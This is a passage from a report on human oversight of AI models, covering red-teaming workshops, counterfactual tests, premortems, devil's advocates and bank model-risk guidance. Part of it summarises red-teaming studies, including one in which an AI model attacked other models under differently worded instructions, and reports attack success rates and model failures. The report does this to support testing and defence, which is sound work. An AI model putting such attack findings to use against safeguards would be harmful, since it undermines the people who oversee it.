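Staff who explore freely can find failures that no organiser thought of, but they test some tasks and models more than others. In the clinical workshop, 15 of the 32 failing prompts asked about treatment, two about documentation and one about prognosis. Participants also tested ChatGPT more than the other models because they preferred it. The small number of reported failures in documentation may only mean that few people tested it.

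Assigning themes to staff spreads their effort and can direct it towards serious errors, as splitting the task did in *Beat the Machine*. A later design, in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gives workers a simple rule that approximates when the model is confident and challenges them to find cases where the model is wrong. The benefits office might tell staff that the model almost always recommends payment when the tenancy agreement and the bank statement show the same rent. Staff would then try to invent a claim that meets this condition but should be refused.

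People given themes may not look beyond them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned. To test how much the wording matters, they took instructions written for people in five real exercises, rewrote them to name a broad kind of harm, a narrower kind or one specific harm, and gave them to an AI model that attacked four other models and itself. Across almost 21,000 usable attempts, the attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broad wording, 16.1% with the narrower wording and 17.3% with the specific wording.

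Those averages combine opposite patterns. For physical harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific, while for psychological harm the most specific wording worked best. Instructions with examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but the examples came with particular source texts, and something else in those texts may explain the gap. No people took part, so the results do not show how staff would respond to the same wording.

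Experiments with people have not yet settled whether testers do better with free exploration or with guidance. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 professional AI testers first worked unaided for about ten minutes, then with prompts based on categories of risk, and finally for about 30 minutes with prompts written from the viewpoint of invented characters. Because everyone followed this order and had more time in the last session than in the first, any benefit from the characters could be due to practice or extra time. A sensible compromise is to begin with free exploration, check the log halfway through and assign the areas nobody has tested.

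### Alone or in pairs

In Beat the Machine, individuals tried to make the classifier fail, whereas the medical exercises used groups. None of them compared the two arrangements, so the argument for either rests on what it allows people to do. Twenty people working alone can follow twenty different ideas, and nobody has to defend a strange one to a colleague. But they will tend to miss failures that take two kinds of knowledge to find. For example, a caseworker may know that seasonal workers have irregular payslips without knowing that the model averages the last three months.

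Staff working in pairs can combine what they know about the claims and the model, and one partner can question the other's doubtful failures before they reach the judge. But pairs follow half as many ideas as the same people working alone, and the more confident partner may choose them all. Staff could spend the first ten minutes alone writing down cases to try, then pair up so that one person knows the claims and the other knows the model.

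### What the sessions revealed about brittleness

The medical exercises tested models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. The older models' failures are still useful as examples of what domain experts think to try. One workshop group gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and it described a significant improvement. Chang and colleagues' participants used a patient note that listed a caesarean section among past operations, and the model answered that the patient had never been pregnant.

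Wording alone could change the result. When participants asked whether it was appropriate to leave a patient's health information in a public place, ChatGPT answered no. When they asked it to write a letter containing a diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace, it did so without a warning. A clinician would see that the same rule applies to both requests. For the benefits office, this means testing a rule as it comes up at work, because a model that can recite the savings limit may still fail to apply it to a claim that mentions an inheritance on page six.

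Updates did not reliably remove such failures. For 81 of the 376 prompts in the ChatGPT exercise, GPT-3.5 answered acceptably but at least one later version did not.

The US Defense Department ran a larger pilot in autumn 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 participants, including clinicians and health care analysts, compared three popular language models as tools for summarising clinical notes and as medical advice chatbots, and recorded over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* (2025) adds that the participants were volunteers, used fictional cases and did not know which models they were testing. Officials said some of the biases related to demographics but disclosed little else,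 so outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings were.

### Why the failures do not give an error rate

| Exercise | Participants | Attempts reported | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 80 | 376 prompts, each run on four versions (1,504 answers) | 303 answers |
| Balazadeh and colleagues | 46 | None; the log covered only failures | 32 prompts |
| Wen and colleagues | 42 | 156 | 23% of attempts on books; no verbatim copying of news, science or clinical notes |
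| US Defense Department | Over 200 | No figure in DefenseScoop's report | Over 800 potential problems |

Participants in the ChatGPT exercise set out to write difficult prompts that would expose weaknesses, so the share of bad answers (303, or 20.1% of the total) is not the model's error rate in medicine. The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* comes close to treating it as one when it gives 20.1% as the share of inappropriate answers "in medical contexts". The failure rate also depends on whether one counts answers or prompts. Only 198 of the 376 prompts got an acceptable answer from all four versions, so 47% of the prompts exposed a failure in at least one version.

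The mathematics is simple. Sort claims into types, and let *e*ₖ be the model's error rate on type *k*. If that type makes up a share *w*ₖ of ordinary work and a share *v*ₖ of the attempts in a session, then

ordinary error rate = Σ *w*ₖ × *e*ₖ

session failure rate = Σ *v*ₖ × *e*ₖ.

The session failure rate and the ordinary error rate match only by luck, because staff choose *v*ₖ according to where they expect trouble. Suppose again that the benefits model misreads all claims with four-weekly wages, which make up 3% of the total, and gets 2% of other claims wrong. Its ordinary error rate is 0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 2%, or about 5%. If staff devote half their attempts to four-weekly wages, the session failure rate is 51%. If nobody thinks to try them, it is 2%. A session can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Real sessions are even harder to interpret, since staff also pick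 the most awkward cases within each type.

The clinical workshop's retests suggest that the choice of cases can strongly affect a model's failure rate. GPT-4o failed again on 12 of 17 prompts that participants had reported as failures of GPT-4o, but on only 4 of 14 that they had found with other models. Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern, failing on 3 of 6 of its own reported prompts and 14 of 20 found with other models. Similarly, the 27% in *Beat the Machine* measures how productive the workers' search was, because they could see the classifier's answer before choosing which pages to submit.

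To estimate the ordinary error rate, the office needs a random sample of ordinary claims and a caseworker who decides each one without seeing the model's output. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 such claims, its error rate is probably below 1%. Three hundred failed attacks in a session would not support that conclusion. Still, once a session has alerted staff to four-weekly wages, they can count last month's claims that included them and test a random selection.

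### Whether taking part makes staff more willing to challenge the model

Participants in these sessions challenge a model because the organisers have told them to. None of the medical exercises measured whether they continued to do so in their later work. Chang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a clinician who took part may now check drug doses more closely in a summary, or leave out a patient's race when it is irrelevant.

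*Beyond the Black Box* describes a more recent exercise, a series of six monthly workshops that an American hospital programme ran for doctors in training from July to December 2025. Each workshop replaced a 30-minute journal club session, and the doctors practised appraising AI on their own phones or laptops, using whichever chatbot they preferred. The workshops were closer to lessons than to attacks on the hospital's own system, but they are easy to copy because they are short and fit into the normal timetable. The evidence has a similar gap, because the organisers followed up with surveys, which can record that a doctor feels readier to question an answer but not whether she questions a wrong answer on a busy ward.

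*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), an earlier study, also measured opinion. It examined whether information about a model's confident errors changed how instructors perceived a system that predicts student success.

These sessions may also make staff more willing to challenge everything. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, conclude from earlier research that people who have seen a few conspicuous errors often hesitate to use an AI system on later tasks. The people who bid for the diagram tool lowered their offers only slightly after it failed, so the reaction evidently varies. But staff see little except errors in a failure-finding session, and a caseworker could leave believing that the model is wrong half the time when it is wrong 5% of the time. Organisers can reduce this risk by telling participants the error rate from a random sample and showing them difficult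 claims that the model got right.

The office could test whether the session changed behaviour by inviting a random half of its caseworkers and holding the session for the others a month later. In between, both groups would review the same claims, some with wrong recommendations that had not come up in the session. If those who attended reject more of the wrong recommendations and no more of the correct ones, the session has made them better reviewers. If they reject more of both, it may only have made them more suspicious.

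## Exercises that change one fact and ask what should follow

A failure-finding session can show that the model refused a sound claim, but the file contains dozens of facts, any of which could have caused the refusal. A counterfactual case narrows the search by changing only one fact. Organisers can build counterfactual cases from those the model handles well as well as from its failures.

The exercise has five steps:

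1. The organisers choose a real, closed case, remove anything that identifies a person, and run the unchanged copy to get the model's starting output.
2. They change one fact, along with any document that would contradict it. If the wage changes, so must the payslip. An expert writes down the right decision and the rule behind it.
3. Each participant, working alone, writes down what the decision should be, what the model will recommend, and why.
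4. The organisers run the changed copy and reveal the output.
5. The group compares the answers and finds the reason for each mismatch.

Participants write their own answer before they see the model's output, because seeing it tends to move their answer towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw a model's figure and then gave a final answer. On average, they moved about halfway towards the model's figure, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. Some of that movement may have been sensible, since the model could be right. But an answer that a reviewer writes after seeing the output doesn't show what she would have thought without it.

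When the reviewer and the model disagree, the expert's answer usually shows whether the model is at fault or the reviewer has misunderstood something. If the expert agrees with the reviewer, the model is wrong or never received the fact. The most worrying result is when the reviewer and the model give the same wrong answer, because nobody would question it in ordinary work. The written reasons also matter, because a reviewer who predicts a refusal for the wrong reason may get the next case wrong.

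The discussion should end with a rule, a document or a record of the data the model received. Without one, people who have just seen the output can usually think of a justification for it. If two experts disagree about the right answer, the organisers should drop the case and send the question to whoever writes the rules.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

An invariance test changes a fact that should make no difference, so the output should stay where it was. A directional test changes a fact that should make a difference, and the organisers state beforehand which way the output should move. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score on the original case and *f*(*x*′) its score on the changed copy. The model passes an invariance test if

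|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *t*

and a directional test for a higher score if

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) ≥ *d*,

where *t* is the largest movement the organisers will ignore and *d* is the smallest they expect. Both tests compare two outputs, so nobody needs to know whether the original score was right. An office needs both, because a model that gives every applicant the same score passes every invariance test.

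Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the two tests from software engineering for models that process language. Other researchers had already swapped names in sentences to see whether a model's answer changed. The paper's method, CheckList, organized such tests in a grid, with the abilities a model needs as rows and the kinds of test as columns. One of the models tested was a Google tool that classifies text as positive or negative. When the researchers changed only the place names in tweets about airlines, the tool's classification changed on 20.8% of them. When they added a clearly negative phrase, such as "You are lame", its score became more positive on 34.6%. These results date from 2019 and 2020 and don't show how current tools perform.

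CheckList's directional tests failed a tool only if its score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1, so a tool whose score didn't change when the insult was added would pass. A bank that wants missed payments to count against an applicant should set *d* above zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method with people, spending about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a similar tool that had already been tested extensively. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them invariance or directional tests, and had time to build 20. These exposed many faults the team had not known about, but there was no comparison group to show what five hours of ordinary testing would have found.

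Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience of language models two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 faults worth fixing. The six who received a list of abilities to test averaged 5.5, and the six who also had templates for producing examples averaged 6.2. But all of them wrote only simple tests with known answers, so the study supports giving testers the list and does not show that it helps to use invariance or directional tests, which change an input and check whether the output responds as it should.

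In the study, participants without templates often tested the right idea but missed the fault because they tried only five to seven examples per test, compared with 198 for those with templates. An office should therefore make the same change in ten or twenty different files before concluding that the model handles it well.

Changed cases can also help people recognise a faulty model. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants compared two game-playing programs, one flawed. Without explanations, 57% picked the flawed one, compared with 90% of those who saw slightly altered game situations in which the program would have acted differently. The participants knew they were looking for a flaw, however.

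### One credit application in four versions

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of £8,000. She earns £2,500 a month, or £30,000 a year, pays £800 a month in rent and has missed no payments in the past year. The bank's model estimates a 4% risk that she will not repay, and it recommends refusal at 8% or more. Bank policy says that an applicant's address must not affect the decision and that three missed payments within a year mean refusal. The organisers prepare four versions of her application, each with one change:

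| Change | Expected response | Model's response | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different postcode in the same town | No movement (invariance test) | Risk rises to 9%; refuse | The model breaks bank policy |
| Three missed payments in the past year | Risk rises; refuse (directional test) | Risk rises to 13%; refuse | The model is right, and anyone who expected approval needs to learn the rule |
| Monthly income of £2,500 entered as annual income | A warning, and no decision until someone corrects the figure | Risk rises to 31%; refuse, with no warning | The form lacks a check, so reviewers must compare income with the payslips |
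| A note from an adviser, which the model cannot read, that her job ends this month | The bank holds the loan and reassesses her | Risk stays at 4%; approve | Only the reviewer can act on this fact |

Staff will probably argue most about the postcode. Someone may object that people in the second postcode really do default more often. That could be true, but the bank's policy forbids using postcodes, so the model is still at fault. In a bank without such a policy, the exercise could not settle whether the model was at fault, and staff would have to ask the bank's lawyers or managers.

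In the missed-payments case, the model is right and some of the staff may be wrong. Suppose four out of ten reviewers predict approval because the missed payments were £15 phone bills, although the policy counts missed payments regardless of size. In ordinary work, these four would override correct refusals, which is under-reliance. A drill with only wrong outputs would never reveal this.

The income error is harder to notice because the refusal fits the figure on the screen. A reviewer who asks only whether £2,500 a year is too little for this loan will accept the refusal. The error becomes visible when the reviewer compares that figure with the rent, because the applicant apparently spends £9,600 a year on housing, nearly four times her income.

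Participants should write down separately what the decision should be and what the model will recommend. In the job-loss example, the bank should refuse the loan, but the model will recommend approval because it doesn't use the notes. A reviewer who predicts that the model will recommend refusal has understood the applicant's situation but wrongly believes that the model takes the notes into account. When it recommends approval in a real case, she may assume that it has already considered a job loss recorded there.

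Staff can easily read too much into one pair of files. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studied how people interpret counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different output. Seven participants assumed that the facts in the smallest such change had mattered most in the original decision. Some also assumed that a pattern for one applicant would hold for others. At the bank, staff might conclude that missed payments affect the model's output more than anything else, or that one missed payment would add three points. The exercise supports neither conclusion, though more versions of the file could test both.

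### From one applicant to a recession

The organisers can also change a condition that affects many cases at once. To simulate a recession, they might take 50 old applications, lower the incomes and add recent job losses. A model that learned from good years might still rank the applicants correctly but estimate every risk at half its true level. With a cutoff of 8%, the bank would lend to people with a true risk of up to 16%. Staff might be able to keep using the model, because lowering the cutoff to 4% would restore the old standard.

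A new fraud pattern needs a different response. Suppose the organisers put the same forged employer's letter into ten applications. Each file looks normal by itself, so even a careful reviewer may approve it. The forgery shows only when someone compares the files. The bank could temporarily stop the model from approving applications that rely on such letters and keep using it for the rest.

Suppose the feed of missed-payment records fails and the software fills the gap with zeros. Every applicant now looks reliable, and no alert appears. Staff might notice that the share of applicants with no missed payments has jumped from 70% to 100% overnight. They should stop using the model at once, because it no longer receives information that the policy requires it to use.

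A recession changes several facts at once, so staff can't tell from a strange result which one caused it. The organisers should first test a lower income and a job loss in separate files, then test both in one file.

Staff should stop using a model when they would make better decisions without it. If staff working alone get a share *m* of cases wrong, and *e* and *c* are again the model's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, they should stop when

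*e* × (1 − *c*) > *m*.

Suppose the bank's model is normally wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers catch 40% of its errors, and staff working alone would get 4% of cases wrong. With the model and review, 3% of decisions are wrong, so the model is worth keeping. If the failed feed raises the model's error rate to 20% and reviewers catch the same share, 12% of decisions are wrong, and staff should work without it. The comparison leaves out correct outputs that reviewers reject and the delays of working by hand. Staff working alone may also make more errors than usual in a recession.

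Some faults justify stopping a model however well it performs on average. In the CheckList study, participants rated each fault from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that "no model with this bug should be in production". A bank could use the same scale and decide beforehand which conditions would rate a 5, what signs would reveal them, who could stop the model and how staff would decide cases while it is stopped.

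### Imagining that the model was wrong

Staff have to think of such conditions before they can prepare for them, which is difficult when the model appears to be working. Psychologists have tested several ways to help people imagine that they are wrong.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 people. In one, people with strong views on the death penalty judged research about it. In the other, people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They prompted others to consider the opposite, for example by asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The prompts reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

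The method also works on numbers. An anchor is a figure that influences a person's own estimate, as a model's score may. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that an anchor had less influence on experts who listed arguments against it. Before accepting a 4% risk, a reviewer could write one line stating the fact in the file that most suggests the figure is too low.

In *The debiasing effect of counterfactual mind-sets* (2003), Kray and Galinsky prompted groups to think about how events might have turned out differently before giving them a decision to make. These groups then looked for more information that contradicted their view. In later experiments, groups of three that discussed a murder mystery after a similar prompt shared more of the facts that only one member knew, and identified the murderer more often. Kray and colleagues argue that the prompt leaves people in the habit of looking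 for connections, whatever the original thought was about. That habit would help with a file in which the rent contradicts the income. But these were laboratory tasks with an indirect prompt, and an office can ask its reviewers directly what in the file contradicts the output.

In a premortem, a group imagines that a plan has already failed and explains why. Gary Klein's *Performing a project premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007) describes the method. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person independently writes down reasons, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. The US National Weather Service adopted an earlier version of the method, and its handout, *The Pre-Mortem*, allows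 about an hour. At the bank, the leader might say, "It is October 2027, and we have had to compensate 300 customers because of this model. Write down what happened."

### More reasons are not always better decisions

As Collins points out in *The premortem*, participants in the original 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The Harvard Business Review article overstates this result by claiming that imagining the event this way makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it.

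A longer list of harms can still be useful if someone has time to deal with the extra ones. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that helps people who build AI applications think about possible harms. After using it, participants listed more harms on their own, with no change in the harms' average likelihood or severity.

Premortems also reduce confidence, which is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. In a 2010 study that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Those who imagined the plan failing lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. Their confidence also rose more than the other groups' once they had written solutions. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students, and a second experiment with 43 detected no difference between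 doing the exercise alone and in a group.

Imagining a failure may not lead staff to act to prevent it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they were no more likely to take action to improve their results, and they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Office staff might similarly blame the supplier, the budget and the claimants.

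Two experiments found more practical benefits. In a 2016 experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Collins reports that, compared with teams that brainstormed, the premortem teams identified more risks that an expert panel considered both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. In the other, which Peabody describes in *Improving Planning* (2017), 52 army cadets carried out field exercises in teams. They committed fewer fouls after using a premortem than after using the standard military check, and planning took no longer.

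Peabody's second experiment suggests that asking about failure may matter more than the technique used to ask. In it, 72 people did either a premortem or a worst-case exercise, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions they produced. EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, favourably reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, but the reviewers already used the method.

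None of these studies involved staff who check an automated model. An office that tries a premortem should ask each participant for at least one cause that the office controls, then assign someone to act on it. "Nobody noticed that the missed-payment data had stopped" is a useful answer because the organisers can test it with the failed-feed exercise.

### Counterfactual explanations beside the model's advice

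Software can also produce counterfactuals during ordinary work. The review *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected customer she would have received the loan if she had asked for $2,000 less. This takes less effort than the exercise because the software chooses the change and the reviewer doesn't have to predict the result. An office needs to know whether such explanations help reviewers reject wrong advice without also making them reject correct advice.

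In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) tested counterfactual explanations with seven therapists and ten people with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and judged the quality of the movement. They gave their own assessment first, then saw the model's, and could change their answer. In one condition, the system displayed the three measurements that most influenced the model's output. In the other, it also described changes to those measurements that would reverse the output. Each condition had eight cases, and the model was wrong in five of them.

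According to the abstract, counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance by 21%. The detailed results show a larger reduction, but also more rejections of correct outputs. Across all participants, each condition produced 85 decisions about wrong outputs and 51 about correct ones. With counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs, which raised the catch rate by about 46 percentage points. They also rejected 10 more correct outputs, which raised the false-challenge rate by about 20 points. The abstract's 21% appears to be the net gain of 29 right decisions out of 136.

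That tradeoff looks good when the model is wrong in five cases out of eight. If a model were wrong in only 50 cases out of 1,000, the same shifts would mean catching 23 more errors and rejecting about 186 more correct outputs. This is only an illustration, since people would probably behave differently if errors were that rare. The benefit may also be smaller than the counts suggest. On the cases with wrong outputs, Lee and Chew compared participants' final answers with their first ones, using a score of up to 100. After seeing the wrong output, therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points without counterfactuals and 2.8 with them. Inexperienced participants' scores fell by 18.0 without and 14.0 with. Part of the gap in the counts may therefore have existed before anyone saw the model's output. Participants also took longer with counterfactuals, at 75 seconds per decision and 57 without.

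Later studies have mixed results. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved performance, particularly among participants who had heard that the model's accuracy was low. Those who believed it was high may have trusted the predictions too readily to study the explanations. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations that gave a range of values made people rely on the model more, while explanations with a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key facts from participants. Greater reliance can lead people to accept more errors, so it is not necessarily a benefit.

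*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an average can hide this, although its explanations were not counterfactual. Appropriate reliance, which counts both following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the basic display to 66.9% with the richest one. It rose because participants followed the advice more often and the advice was correct in 75% of trials, but they did not get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

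Explanations seem to help most when they make a mistake easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed people a model's route through a maze. When the display highlighted the point where the route went through a wall, people followed the wrong advice less often than when the explanation stopped there. A counterfactual could expose the bank's income error in a similar way. If the screen showed that the bank would have approved the loan with an annual income of £20,000, a reviewer who had seen the payslips would know that the applicant already earns £30,000. The counterfactual could not reveal the job loss, because software cannot build an explanation from a fact the model never received.

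Timing may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations of why the advice might be wrong, shown only when a user's trust was above 8 out of 10. These explanations reduced over-reliance and improved final decisions in almost every setting.

All these explanations aim to improve the reviewer's current decision. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, also measured how well people decided on their own. Their system predicted the answer a person was likely to give and explained how the model's choice differed from it. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the model's choice, and participants were no less accurate when they had the model's help. In a counterfactual exercise, the organisers don't have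 to predict the reviewer's answer, because she has already written it down. They can explain how her reasoning differs from the model's, then give her another changed case to see whether she has learned from the explanation.

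## Meetings in which someone must argue against the model

A reviewer who spots a problem in the model's output may still have to convince someone who can act on it. When a group or a manager makes the final decision, the organisation can hold a meeting in which one person must argue against the output. The meeting uses the original file, not an altered one as in a counterfactual exercise, and the decision affects a real person.

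### How the meeting works

A benefits office could run the meeting like this:

1. Before the meeting, each participant reads the file without the model's output and writes down a decision and the main reason for it.
2. The caseworker who would sign the decision presents the model's recommendation, the facts that support it and any documents the model did not receive.
3. The critic argues against the recommendation and asks for any evidence she needs.
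4. A manager with the authority to reject the recommendation makes the decision. She gives her own view last, so that the others don't simply agree with her.
5. Someone who has not taken a side writes down the objections, the decision and the reasons.

Someone who knows the model should attend to answer questions, but should not decide, because an objection may reflect badly on their own work.

Suppose the model recommends refusing a claim because the claimant has £18,000 in the bank and the limit is £16,000. The critic notices that £15,000 of it arrived three weeks ago. In a note, the claimant says this money came from the sale of her late mother's house and that two-thirds of it belongs to her brothers. If so, only £8,000 of the savings is hers and she is under the limit. The critic asks for the solicitor's letter about the sale and asks someone to rerun the claim with savings of £8,000,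 to see whether the model still recommends refusal.

The critic should be able to demand the original documents, a list of the data the model received, the model's error rate on a random sample of similar claims, and a rerun with one fact changed. She should also be able to have someone phone the claimant, who may know things not in the file. The manager sets a deadline for missing evidence so that repeated requests don't leave the claimant waiting for her rent money.

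If the manager overrules the objection, the record should let someone who wasn't there understand why. In this case, it would show that the critic believed £10,000 belonged to the brothers, that the solicitor's letter had not arrived by the deadline, and that the manager refused the claim because the account was in the claimant's name alone. It would also include the manager's name, what would prove the critic right (such as a successful appeal), and when someone will check. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* similarly notes that good documentation helps banks track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

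A half-hour meeting of four people uses two hours of staff time, so the office cannot hold one for every claim. It should choose claims where a mistake would do serious harm, and add a few at random. If it discusses only claims that a caseworker already doubts, it will miss the errors that caseworkers confidently accept, as most participants in the coding study did with silent defects.

### Choosing the critic

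The easiest way to get a critic is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whatever she privately thinks. This seems to be better than having no critic. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk found in a 1990 review that people made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate than without one. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also conclude that earlier studies favoured the method over relying on undisputed expert advice.

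In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart also note that disagreement stops helping once conflict becomes intense. The manager should therefore keep the argument focused on the file rather than on the caseworker who prepared it.

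Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, asked whether someone playing a part has the same effect as someone who truly disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, reading arguments that they believed came from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Each participant learned that at least two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, another person argued for a high one, and participants were told either that this was his real opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in their effect came from what participants believed about him.

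Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarises an earlier study, apparently this one, in which the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. A manager could leave such a meeting more confident in the model's wrong recommendation.

Nemeth and colleagues compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The real dissenter led to better results than all three. A critic was therefore less effective when people knew she had been assigned her argument, even if she believed it.

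In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, but that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared a devil's advocate with no advocate and Nemeth compared one with a real dissenter. The findings suggest that an office should look for a real dissenter before appointing a devil's advocate. It can find one by checking the decisions that participants write down before the meeting. If one of four caseworkers would have paid a claim that the model recommends refusing, she should make the case for paying it. The manager should introduce her as a colleague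 who reached a different decision, not as the devil's advocate.

If everyone agrees with the model, the office can still appoint a critic, and should choose someone who knows something the others don't, such as a caseworker who used to handle inheritance cases. A short premortem can supply further objections. The role should rotate, partly so that no one becomes known as the colleague who always objects. Assigning the role gives junior staff some protection, because they can raise a doubt without seeming to attack their manager. Real dissent works better than assigned criticism, but an office whose staff are afraid to disagree may have to start with assigned critics.

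### Why a second reviewer may not help

A cheaper arrangement is to have two people check each output without holding a meeting. If each catches a share *c* of the errors and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)².

If two reviewers each catch 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they would catch 64%. But their misses are unlikely to be independent if both see the same recommendation, or if each expects the other to check.

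NASA-funded research in *Automation*, by Linda Skitka with Kathleen Mosier, tested whether a second person helped. In the experiment, 144 students worked on a simulated flight, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments and also did arithmetic problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

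The researchers also varied the training. They told one group of crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and told a second group that they must. They told a third group to check and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews in each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six. The second person, the training and the prompt made no detectable difference. Crews also followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and again neither the second person nor the prompt had a detectable effect. Only training about the errors helped:

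| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Crews could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Crews must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Crews must check, and learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

The crews that learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Their training explained the problem in advance, which is different from practising on real failures. It also did not reduce omission errors, so a critic in a meeting should ask what is missing from the output as well as what is wrong with it.

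NASA ran a parallel study in which professional pilots working in pairs also showed automation bias. It included no pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped. The student experiment did compare pairs with individuals, but each pair shared one screen and only one member could act. Skitka had noted beforehand that people often make less effort when they share responsibility for a task, but the experiment did not test whether this explained the results.

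Two reviewers may do better if they work separately. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, a second person reviews the first person's decision. In the parallel version, both decide without knowing the other's view, which keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. Participants in a challenge meeting get the same advantage if they write down their decisions beforehand.

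### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks face a similar problem when the people who build a model also know it best. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that called for "effective challenge" of models. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), effective challenge under that guidance depended on incentives, competence and influence.

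On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) designates SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes, from its development to the monitoring of its use. They must know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to remain objective, and have enough standing and influence in the organisation to get the model changed.

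A bank's experts challenge the model itself, while the critic in a benefits meeting challenges one recommendation. Both need expertise, independence and influence. A critic without expertise won't know that money in the claimant's account may belong to the claimant's brothers. She may hold back if the model's owner writes her annual review. If she has no influence, the recommendation may stand even when her objection is right.

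The EDPS gives an example from 2020, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

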